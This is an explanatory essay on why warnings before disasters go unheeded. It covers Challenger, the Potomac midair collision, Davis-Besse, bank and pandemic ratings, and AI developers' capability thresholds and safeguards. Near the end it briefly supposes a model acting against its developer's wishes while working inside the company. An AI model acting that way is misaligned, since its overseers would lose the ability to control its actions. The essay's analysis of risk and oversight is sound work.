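The space shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against hot gas. Before Challenger's last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had examined these joints on boosters recovered from the sea after 23 launches. On seven of those launches, hot gas had scorched or leaked past an O-ring. One of the worst cases followed the coldest of these launches, at 53°F, in January 1985. That July, Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly warned the company's managers in writing that a failed joint could kill the crew.

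On the evening of January 27, 1986, with temperatures below freezing forecast for the morning, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch. NASA's managers objected that O-rings had also been damaged at 75°F. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

The presidential commission that investigated found that managers had compared the temperatures only of the flights with damage. Those seven ranged from 53 to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. The pattern appears when the 16 undamaged flights are added:

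| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been 1 in 253. Anyone with the full list of flights could have worked this out in a few minutes.

Three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, did a fuller analysis in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), using only data from before the accident. For each of the six joints between segments, they estimated

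ln(odds of damage) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × (temperature in °F)

At 70°F this gives a 5% chance of damage to each joint. At 31°F, the temperature at Challenger's launch, the chance is 82%, or about five damaged joints out of six. A damaged joint usually still held, so the statisticians also estimated how often both O-rings in a joint would fail. They put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F at 13% or more, against about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F.

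The 13% estimate is uncertain, because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any earlier launch and there was little data on complete failures. It was still an extraordinary risk to take to avoid a delay. Yet if the estimate was about right, Challenger was likely to return safely. If it had, NASA would have had a record of a successful launch at 31°F, and the engineers' advice would have looked like a false alarm.

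### The Potomac collision, 2025

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following a charted route down the Potomac River, and the jet was crossing that route to land on runway 33. Helicopters were supposed to stay below 200 feet there, but the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Even a helicopter that stayed below the limit and flew along the eastern shore as expected would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path.

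Radar had been recording close encounters there for years. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board, gives these counts for airliners and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, out of 944,179 flight operations:

| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile | Under 400 feet | 15,214 |
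| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 |

The 15,214 total includes the two smaller groups. Most of these were not near misses in the ordinary sense, since the pilots may have had each other in sight and been following the rules.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, had these data but did not monitor them. Its software for automatically flagging risky operations also produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, explains in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) that FAA reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of the 874 as a near midair collision. The airline that operated the jet could not see the radar data. Most helicopter operators didn't know they had been setting off collision alarms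 in airliners, and the Army's database of near misses had no entries for the area.

After a helicopter and a jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or closing that stretch of the helicopter route. They later asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on pilots' charts. The FAA refused, saying hotspots were for hazards on the ground.

One standard safety measure missed close encounters on the stretch near Reagan National where the collision happened. It counts how often equipment on airliners orders the pilot to climb or descend because another aircraft is too close, and the equipment doesn't issue these orders below about 900 feet. The airport looked safer than average by this measure, with 13.9 orders per 10,000 flights compared with 21.7 nationally, and more than 100 other airports had higher rates.

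A careful reader could not have predicted a collision from the counts alone. By the rule of three, 85 very close encounters without a collision show only that fewer than about 3.5% of such encounters end in one. At 26 encounters a year, that could mean almost one collision a year or one in a thousand years. The danger was clearer from the route itself. In the 13 months before the accident, 49% of the helicopters on that stretch exceeded the altitude limit at some point, which could use up the whole 75-foot margin. Without that margin, avoiding a collision depended on the pilots seeing each other, often at night, and on a controller noticing if they didn't.

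### Signals followed by nothing

In all three cases somebody had described the danger accurately. But people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Baruch Fischhoff showed this in a 1975 experiment. Volunteers read about an obscure historical conflict and estimated the chance of each possible outcome. Those told that a particular outcome had happened gave it a higher probability, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know.

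People also tend to remember the warnings that a disaster followed. Dunn's memo is famous because of Three Mile Island, and people rarely collect memos about dangers that never materialized. The O-rings were among hundreds of shuttle parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle. The Potomac radar data show encounters concentrated north and south of the airport as well as at the collision site.

Complete counts of warnings, including those not followed by a disaster, are rare. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* describes one such count from four American airports with advanced ground radar. In one month, taxiing aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 40 times, and none collided. The rate was 30 per 100,000 interactions in Memphis and 5 at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York. Memphis may have been more dangerous,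 or its controllers may have been good at moving aircraft close together safely.

Even an accurate indicator produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose a regulator screens 10,000 flight routes with a test that flags 90% of the dangerous ones and only 10% of the safe ones:

| Dangerous routes among the 10,000 | Dangerous routes flagged | Safe routes flagged | Chance that a flagged route is dangerous |
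|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 100 | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

The test is equally good in every row. In the last row, though, a regulator who closed every flagged route would close 111 safe routes for each dangerous one, and would soon be under pressure to stop using the test.

One way around this is to run a second test. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, it will reduce the 1,008 flagged routes in the last row to 108, of which 8 are dangerous. The other way is to choose a response that takes little effort. Spending an hour on the chart for each flagged route would take about 112 hours per dangerous route found, which is easily worth it. Dunn's proposal also took little effort to start, since the first step was a letter to the plants. This makes the failures harder to excuse as a lack of foresight, because nobody had to be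 sure that a disaster was coming to justify sending a letter, waiting for a warmer day or reconsidering a helicopter route.

False alarms still wear people down. An audible alarm warns controllers when aircraft are on conflicting paths, and Homendy cites an estimate that 81–87% of its alerts are nuisances. At Reagan National, it could be heard during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the collision. It also sounded for the helicopter and the jet about 20 seconds before they collided. The controller responded within six seconds by asking the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, but did not order either aircraft to turn. The alarm sounds the same whether a conflict is trivial or deadly, and the NTSB wants the FAA to change that.

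### How lucky escapes change decisions

A near miss can also make people less careful. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, business school researchers at Georgetown University, tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or was saved only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed.

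In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to drive on through a dust storm that might wreck it. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more likely to drive. A clean record is some evidence of safety when the risk is unknown, but these participants knew the odds, and they seem to have felt safer even though the earlier escapes gave them no new information about the danger.

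The way a near miss is described also affects how people respond to it. In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon asked people about insuring a house against storms. Those who were told that the house had come through previous storms undamaged were less inclined to buy insurance, but this effect disappeared or reversed when the description made clear how close the damage had come. The same event can be reported as "the rover survived" or "the rover nearly died", and people filling in a form that covers only whether anyone was harmed will give the more reassuring description.

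Those decisions were about imaginary rovers and houses, but Dillon and Tinsley then studied real American airlines between 1990 and 2007, with Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University. According to Claims Journal's summary of the study, airlines learned from near misses when the event belonged to a recognized category that was known to have caused accidents before. Otherwise they tended to miss the lesson. The researchers give the example of landings that are too steep and too fast, which pilots had made before without trouble. In 2000, a Southwest Airlines flight that landed this way at Burbank, California, crashed through a metal fence and stopped near a gas station.

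This helps explain the Davis-Besse and Potomac cases. In 1977, regulators feared other kinds of accident more than a small leak made worse by the operators. FAA reviewers had a category for near midair collisions but put none of the 874 flagged reports in it. No category of event has yet caused an AI catastrophe, so if AI developers behave like the airlines, they will learn least from the near misses that come closest to one.

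### Normalization of deviance

The O-rings are harder to explain in this way, because engineers had recognized the damage as a problem for years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered an explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The original design allowed no damage to the O-rings. When some appeared on an early flight, engineers studied it, decided that the joint had enough margin, and classed it as an acceptable risk. They later accepted worse damage in the same way. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually redefine a departure from their own standards as normal because nothing terrible follows it. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly risking lives.

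On one space shuttle flight before the Challenger disaster, gas eroded an O-ring a third of the way to the depth at which it would fail, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the disaster, objected that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so the damage showed that engineers did not understand the joint.

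Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected in a 1999 afterword to *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan's account substitutes culture for power. On the night before the launch, the engineers did not see the danger as normal. They opposed launching, and managers used their authority to overrule them. This is a fair description of that night, but it doesn't explain why many of the same engineers had approved flights with damaged seals over the previous four years. Vaughan's theory can also look unfalsifiable, because any organization that changes its standards before an accident can be accused afterwards of normalizing deviance. Its best support came in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up after a piece of insulating foam damaged its wing. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance issue.

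Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI companies. They look for four mechanisms:

- **Production pressure:** those who urge caution have to prove that a release is dangerous, when developers should have to prove that it is safe.
- **False assurance from past success:** each model released without a catastrophe makes stricter standards for the next one harder to argue for.
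- **Structural secrecy:** the division of labor keeps safety findings from the people who decide on releases.
- **Weak independent oversight:** developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies.

All four are plausible, and there is a precedent for the second. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that a flight control system for its 737 MAX had already performed well in a military tanker. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways, and two 737 MAX planes crashed.

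Barkett and colleagues studied three famous disasters, and they acknowledge that these cases can show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure. They also acknowledge that their evidence about AI companies is ambiguous, since a company that loosens its safety policy may be lowering its standards or may have learned that an old rule was useless. They suggest checking whether policy changes follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest normalization of deviance. Researchers could do this now with published policies, but the results would be hard to interpret because new models bring safety findings and competitive pressure in the same months.

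### Warnings that led to action

Some warnings are heeded but don't reach everyone who needs them. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. They reported it, and United alerted its other pilots, but TWA's pilots heard nothing. Six weeks later, on December 1, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The disaster led to the confidential reporting system that American pilots still use, which NASA runs so that lessons from one airline can reach the others.

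A more complete success came at Davis-Besse itself. In 2001, workers at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina found cracks in metal nozzles that pass through the lid of a reactor. The NRC then required every plant with a similar design to report in writing on the condition of its nozzles. Davis-Besse negotiated a delay of several weeks, then shut down to inspect. In March 2002, workers found that acid leaking from a crack had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was still holding in the cooling water. The plant had overlooked its own warning signs for years, including rust that kept clogging its air filters, and it acted only because of the warning from Oconee.

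The Potomac case also includes a small success. Homendy reports that one helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been triggering alarms in airliners. The operator did this without anyone having to convince it that a collision was likely.

The warnings that worked reached people who could easily change what they were doing. Differences in the quality of the warnings don't explain the outcomes, since Dunn's memo was at least as clear as the NRC's letter about nozzles, and the controllers' proposal to move the route was as specific as anything United told its pilots. The NRC also demanded an answer to its letter, whereas Dunn's colleagues could leave the question open for a year, and members of the controllers' group recalled that senior FAA managers never explained why they hadn't moved the route. Barkett and colleagues recommend similarly requiring AI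 companies to respond in writing to safety objections and to let someone outside the chain of command review them.

A duty to respond to safety recommendations doesn't guarantee action, even after a disaster. The FAA closed the stretch of helicopter route near the airport about six weeks after the collision. In its final report, the NTSB made 33 further recommendations to the FAA, and by September 2026 it had judged 11 of the FAA's responses unacceptable, according to Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*. One dispute was over equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. A month earlier, Skores (2026) had reported in *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump’s Marine One helicopter* that aircraft were still getting too close together.

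## Did official ratings show in advance who would fail?

Bert Dunn and the controllers at Reagan National each warned of one specific danger. A regulator with a hundred reactors or several thousand banks to watch can't follow up every warning like that, so it combines many signs of trouble into a score or rating and sends its inspectors to the worst performers. Banks, countries and nuclear plants were all rated this way shortly before major failures, so researchers can check whether the ones that failed had worse ratings than the rest.

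To check whether a rating predicted failures, we need both its hit rate, which is the share of eventual failures it flagged, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of survivors it flagged. A regulator who flagged banks by tossing a coin would have a hit rate of 50%, but also a false alarm rate of 50%.

### Large banks before the 2007–2009 crisis

A bank's capital is roughly the value of what it owns minus what it owes to depositors and other lenders. If its losses exceed its capital, it is insolvent. Regulators compare capital with assets in two ways. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets, while the risk-weighted ratio divides it by a smaller total in which safer assets count for less. Under the Basel Accord of 1988, the first international agreement on bank capital, the weights ran from zero to 100%.

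The two ratios can rank banks' safety in opposite orders. In an invented example, bank A has $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, half in government bonds with a risk weight of zero and half in mortgages with a weight of 50%. Its risk-weighted assets are $25 billion, so its risk-weighted ratio is 16% and its leverage ratio is 4%. Bank B has $8 billion of capital and $100 billion of business loans with a weight of 100%, so both of its ratios are 8%. A's risk-weighted ratio is twice B's, but its leverage ratio is half B's. If mortgages prove riskier than their weight implies and A loses $5 billion on them, it fails, while B could survive the same loss.

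Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, compared risk-weighted ratios and leverage ratios as predictors of bank failure. Their sample was about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis that followed, 37 of them collapsed or needed a government rescue. The failed banks' risk-weighted ratios had not differed significantly from the survivors', but their leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference significant at the 1% level.

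Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, extended the test to 116 banks, of which 42 failed, and to more indicators. For each one they found the cutoff that best separated the failures from the survivors:

| Measure at the end of 2006 | Median, failed banks | Median, surviving banks | Hit rate minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 3.5% | 4.7% | 0.40 |
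| Stock market value / total assets | 8.1% | 11.9% | 0.40 |
| Loans / deposits | 1.69 | 1.19 | 0.34 |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 7.9% | 8.3% | 0.22 |
| Cash and government bonds / total assets | 4% | 6% | 0.14 |

The last column would be 1 for a perfect indicator and 0 for a coin toss. With a cutoff of 4.15%, the leverage ratio had a hit rate of 74% and a false alarm rate of 35%. These figures overstate how well every indicator would have predicted failures, because Aikman and colleagues chose the cutoffs after they knew which banks had failed.

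They also combined four indicators into a series of yes-or-no questions, which flagged 82% of the banks that failed but also half of those that survived. The Swiss bank UBS was flagged at the first question because its leverage ratio was only 1.7%. The American bank Wachovia passed the two questions about capital. Its heavy borrowing from financial markets counted against it on the third, but it was cleared on the last because its loans were not especially large relative to its deposits. None of the questions covered subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit), and Wachovia's large exposure to them contributed to its downfall.

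The leverage ratio predicted failure as well as it did partly because the crisis was so severe. About half of the banks below the cutoff failed, but that share would drop to about 2% in a period when only 1% of large banks failed.

### Is simpler better?

Haldane and Madouros concluded from their result that complicated systems call for simple rules. The Basel agreements grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in 2010, and from 2004 they encouraged banks to calculate risk weights with their own models. A large bank might have to estimate several million numbers this way, often from 20 to 30 years of loan data and less than five years of market prices. A model with so many adjustable parts can fit accidents of the past that won't recur. In one simulation, Haldane and Madouros generated asset prices from a known formula and tried to forecast how much the prices would vary. A simplified model did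 at least as well as one with the correct form until the models had more than 400 years of daily data.

They found something similar with real banks. They fitted a model with five standard signs of bank health to 100 randomly chosen American banks and used it to predict failures among thousands of others. It did worse than giving every bank the same chance of failure. Even when they fitted it to 1,000 banks, it did worse than a model with only one sign, the share of a bank's assets held in cash, deposits and government bonds.

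But the crisis did not test the most complicated rules. Aikman and colleagues point out that the ratios banks reported in 2006 still used the few risk weights in the 1988 agreement, and that nobody can tell from these data how the later models would have performed. The evidence shows that crude risk weights were misleading for large banks.

The leverage ratio also lost its advantage among smaller banks. Haldane and Madouros examined about 8,500 American banks, of which 442 failed. In that sample, the risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor of failure, while the leverage ratio was not. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang studied 417 failures from 2008 to 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones. Haldane and Madouros suggest that small banks' risks may be easier to model. Another of their explanations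 is that American regulators already enforced a minimum leverage ratio, which a bank could meet while buying riskier assets.

The current Basel rules use both ratios. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) compare this to packing both a coat and a helmet for a ski trip, since the coat prevents frostbite and the helmet prevents head injuries.

Regulators can choose between such measures because so many banks have failed. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) covers most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024. The Richmond Fed puts the dataset at roughly 37,000 banks and more than 5,000 failures. Failing banks typically had mounting losses, shrinking capital and a growing dependence on expensive borrowing. Correia and colleagues conclude that failures are highly predictable from simple figures in published accounts.

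### Warnings of a banking crisis

Crises that affect a country's whole banking system are much rarer than failures of single banks. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann tested several possible warning signs in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The best known is the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the total debt of households and businesses as a percentage of a country's annual output, minus the long-run trend in that percentage. They counted a gap above 9 percentage points as a correct warning if a crisis began within three years.

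The gap was above its threshold before 24 of the 30 crises, a hit rate of 80%. It was also above the threshold in about 21% of the periods that no crisis followed (the false alarm rate). An indicator based on all private debt payments, relative to income, had a hit rate of 68% and a false alarm rate of about 15%. Adding the condition that house prices had recently boomed cut the false alarm rate to about 8% and barely changed the hit rate. This makes sense because a crisis is more likely when lending has driven up the price of the houses that secure the loans.

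Some of the false alarms may have been early rather than wrong, since the credit gap often opens five to seven years before a crisis. The results are also sensitive to the choice of threshold. In Britain, a threshold of 9 points would have caught the crises of both 1991 and 2007, but anything above 11.5 would have missed the 2007 crisis.

As a rule of thumb, the paper puts the chance of a crisis after a warning at about 50%. In mid-2017, both the credit gap and the debt payments indicator were above their thresholds in Canada, China and Hong Kong. None had a systemic banking crisis in the next three years. At 50% each, three false alarms would happen one time in eight, so this is only mild evidence against the indicators. A government could still reasonably respond to a 50% chance by requiring banks to hold more capital, which costs far less than a crisis.

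### Pandemic preparedness and Covid-19

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, just before Covid-19. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (an American non-profit), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit produced it using public information on 34 indicators chosen with the help of 21 experts. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9.

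The index seemed to be wrong almost as soon as the pandemic began. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 mostly wealthy countries by their cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to May 15, 2020. Countries with better scores on the index tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.41. New Zealand, which the index had placed 35th in the world, performed best. The United States came 32nd of the 36 and Britain 35th.

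Some of the data behind this ranking were plainly unreliable. Recoveries counted for a quarter of each country's result, but the recorded recovery rate was 0.45% in Britain and 124% in New Zealand. Most other early tests also found that the index had failed, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared preparedness scores with Covid death rates in Britain and the larger European Union countries. Early in the pandemic, better-prepared countries had higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 better-prepared countries had lower death rates (−0.55). The scores hadn't changed, so a researcher could have reached opposite conclusions about the index depending on the date.

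Two other problems made prepared countries look worse. They tend to have older populations, whom Covid was far more likely to kill, and they are better at counting deaths. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the virus kills 1% of old people and 0.05% of everyone else in a country with average protection. Two countries have 10 million people each:

| | Prepared country | Unprepared country |
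|---|---|---|
| Old people | 2 million | 0.5 million |
| Deaths expected with average protection | 24,000 | 9,750 |
| Actual deaths | 18,000 | 15,000 |
| Actual deaths / expected deaths | 0.75 | 1.54 |
| Deaths officially recorded | 18,000 | 3,000 |

The prepared country did six times worse according to official records and slightly worse when measured by actual deaths, but it did twice as well after adjustment for age.

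*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) made both corrections for 183 countries. It used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in normal times, instead of official Covid deaths. Before adjusting for age, the correlation between a country's score and its death rate was a weak 0.11, which could have been due to chance. After the adjustment it was −0.39, and a relation remained after adjusting for national income as well.

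It is still unclear whether the index works. Many countries lack good death records, so researchers estimate excess deaths with models. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced their main estimates with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the relation disappeared. They argue, perhaps rightly, that these other estimates rely too heavily on reported Covid deaths. But according to the GHS Index website, some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so they were evaluating their own organization's product.

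New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre reports that higher scores on the index strongly predicted lower excess mortality in places that aren't islands, but had no meaningful relation to it on islands. An island can close its borders to keep a virus out, which may matter more than how many laboratories it has.

Covid was therefore a poor test of the index in its first months, and the results remain ambiguous. Researchers reached opposite answers depending on when they counted deaths, which deaths they counted and what they adjusted for, even though their choices were reasonable. They could have avoided some of this ambiguity by publishing their choices before the pandemic. Even then, the results from all 183 countries would have covered only one virus, and a disease that mainly killed children might have favored different countries.

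### A reactor with nothing but green ratings

The NRC's rating system was nearly two years old in March 2002, when workers found the hole that acid had eaten in the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor. The system gave a color to each inspection finding and to each performance indicator that plants reported about themselves: green for very low risk, then white, yellow and red in order of increasing risk. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, Davis-Besse had received only green ratings. The NRC had also considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer under the previous system. According to Lochbaum's *Rapid Regulator Response* (2016), on a single day in April 2002 the NRC announced that Davis-Besse was among the country's top plants and reported that the corrosion had reduced safety margins more than anything since Three Mile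 Island.

One of the system's measures did pick up the leak. Until mid-1998, the reactor's unexplained loss of cooling water was about 0.06 gallons a minute. It then rose to as much as 0.8 gallons, mostly because of a faulty valve. After FirstEnergy repaired the valve in 1999, the loss stayed between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons, roughly three or four times its level before mid-1998. The NRC's limit was 1 gallon a minute, so the plant passed. Inspectors would have had more reason to worry if they had compared the loss with the plant's own past, as the credit gap compares a country's debt with its past.

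The ratings didn't take other warning signs into account. Workers had to clean acid deposits from the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, which they had seldom needed to do before. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he showed an NRC inspector photographs of rust-colored acid on the lid. The inspector didn't remember them, but told investigators that he wouldn't have thought them significant and would have assumed that the company would clean the lid before restarting. Company records indicated that it had cleaned the lid, but it hadn't finished the job.

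The good rating made the problem harder to find. The NRC inspected plants it considered good performers less often and gave them less attention at its review meetings. The new system also excluded minor matters from inspection reports, so the leak no longer appeared in them. The NRC later estimated, with many uncertainties, that the reactor could have run for only another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed.

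Afterwards the NRC required more thorough examinations of reactor lids and gave inspectors more training on acid and cracking. Its task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. GAO thought these changes made a repeat of the same corrosion unlikely, but left the NRC poorly equipped to notice a different problem. GAO wanted the NRC to develop a method for detecting early signs that a plant's safety was declining, including changes in how the plant's managers approached safety. FirstEnergy, for instance, had spent over a decade putting off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect, mainly because of its cost. In 2004 the NRC refused to develop such a method, arguing that scrutinizing managers in this way would amount to managing the plants itself.

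The same rating system seems to have worked better at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), which judged the system ineffective overall, calls Palo Verde a success because indicators and inspections revealed declining performance there. All three reactors then spent more than four years outside the top category. But nobody knows whether an accident would have happened otherwise. If a rating prompts repairs that prevent a failure, a researcher who only counts failures will record the rating as a false alarm.

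### Why some scores worked better

The more successful measures tracked something directly involved in failure. A bank with a leverage ratio of 3% becomes insolvent if its assets lose slightly more than 3% of their value, so the ratio measures how large a loss the bank can absorb. Much of the health index, by contrast, covers plans and institutions that may or may not work in an emergency. Even a direct measure can miss a problem if its limit is set wrong. The leak at Davis-Besse was part of the mechanism of failure and still got a passing grade.

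Adding more components to a score didn't reliably improve it. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, the health index's rating of government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with mortality, compared with −0.39 for the whole index. This was the strongest of 57 measures, so the gap is probably partly due to luck. Still, combining a good indicator with weak ones can dilute it, and a high total can hide a fatal weakness.

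The evidence that ratings should be independent of the people they rate is more mixed. FirstEnergy gave the NRC misleading records, and stock market values, which outsiders set, predicted bank failures well. But the leverage ratio, which comes from banks' own accounts, did equally well. Its advantage may be that it requires fewer judgments from a bank than a risk model does, so the bank has fewer chances to skew the result. The health index drew on public sources and outside experts, but its record is still disputed.

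Several organizations publish scorecards that grade AI developers on safety. Nobody has been able to test whether poor grades predict who will cause a catastrophe, because there hasn't been one. The first catastrophe wouldn't settle the question, because a worthless scorecard covering five developers would still have a one in five chance of having ranked the one responsible last. A top-ranked developer might also cause the first catastrophe only because it had the most users, much as the prepared countries had the oldest populations. The scorecards' publishers could prepare for a fairer test by stating now which lesser harms their grades should predict, over what period, and how they would adjust for how much each developer's AI is used.

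## Can a capability threshold stand in for harm?

Scorecards grade whole companies, whereas capability thresholds apply to individual models, which developers usually test before release. The leading AI developers have based their safety policies on such thresholds since 2023, long enough to ask whether crossing one has meant much.

### From threat model to safeguard

A capability threshold begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause a catastrophe, how they might do it, and what obstacles they face now. In biology, the usual worry is someone who wants to start an epidemic but lacks the skill. The developer works out what help such a person would need, devises tests of whether a model can provide it, and decides which safeguards a model that passes those tests must have.

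Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the area. The help must be counterfactual, meaning that it goes beyond what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021. New pathogens fall under a higher level, "Critical".

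OpenAI can't watch novices build a pathogen, so it tests models with questions about planning an attack and troubleshooting virology experiments. In July 2025 it had no definitive evidence that its ChatGPT agent could help a novice build one, but it treated the agent as High capability as a precaution. That decision triggered the safeguards. A fast program screens conversations for biological topics, a slower model judges whether the flagged answers are dangerous, and OpenAI can ban the user. Under the 2025 framework, a High capability model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

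Other frameworks follow the same sequence, with some differences:

- **Anthropic** began in 2023 with AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories. The third version of its policy, from 2026, relies more on periodic risk reports that argue the case for safety. In an exchange that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that this version drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop by itself if it can't provide enough assurance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary flexibility.
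- **Google DeepMind** calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets alert levels below them, to leave time for a response. Its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model reached the alert level for help with weapons of mass destruction in 2025.
- **The EU's Code of Practice** for general-purpose AI (2025) asks the companies that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They may add estimates of risk, or of the model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave.

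The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. An overseer who counts crossings from one year to the next would have to check whether a change in the count came from the models or from new definitions.

### What capability leaves out

Harm from misuse also depends on how many people have access to a model, how many of them want to cause harm, what they could have done without it, and whether the safeguards hold. As a rough formula,

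added risk per year = attempts × chance that safeguards fail × (chance of success with the model − chance of success without it)

Here are two invented models of equal capability:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's chance of success with the model's help | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Chance of success without it | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| People with access | 100 million | 10 million |
| Attempts per year, if one user in 10 million tries | 10 | 1 |
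| Chance that the safeguards fail | 20% | 2% |
| Added risk of catastrophe per year | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000 |

Model A is a hundred times more dangerous than Model B, but the two would score the same on any capability test. A weaker model can be more dangerous than either. Suppose Model C adds only half a percentage point to an attacker's chance of success, but has 100 million users and no safeguards. It adds a risk of 1 in 20 per year. B would meet a threshold of one percentage point and C would not, although C is 250 times more dangerous than B.

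The comparison with existing means can also mislead. If an equally capable model is already available for free, a new one adds nothing to anyone's chance of success, so its developer can truthfully report no added risk, and so can the next developer. Each release looks harmless, even though the world is more dangerous than it was before the first of these models came out. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed baseline of 2021, but the comparison then doesn't measure the effect of releasing one more model.

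Keeping a model private also doesn't reduce the number of possible attempts to zero. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that harm can arise from a model that never reaches the public, and that risk comes from a company's systems, hardware and governance together. A thief might steal the model, or the model might act against its developer's wishes while working inside the company.

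The formula does provide one strong argument for capability thresholds. If a model gives an attacker no help, the last factor is zero, so the added risk is zero regardless of the number of users or the quality of the safeguards. Low capability can therefore be good evidence of low risk, provided that the tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it. High capability is poor evidence of high risk, so the threshold is most useful for showing that a model is too weak to matter.

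### Working backwards from acceptable risk

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that developers should start from how much risk is acceptable. A risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Developers would use such limits to help set their capability thresholds, then base most day-to-day decisions on the capability thresholds because these are easier to test.

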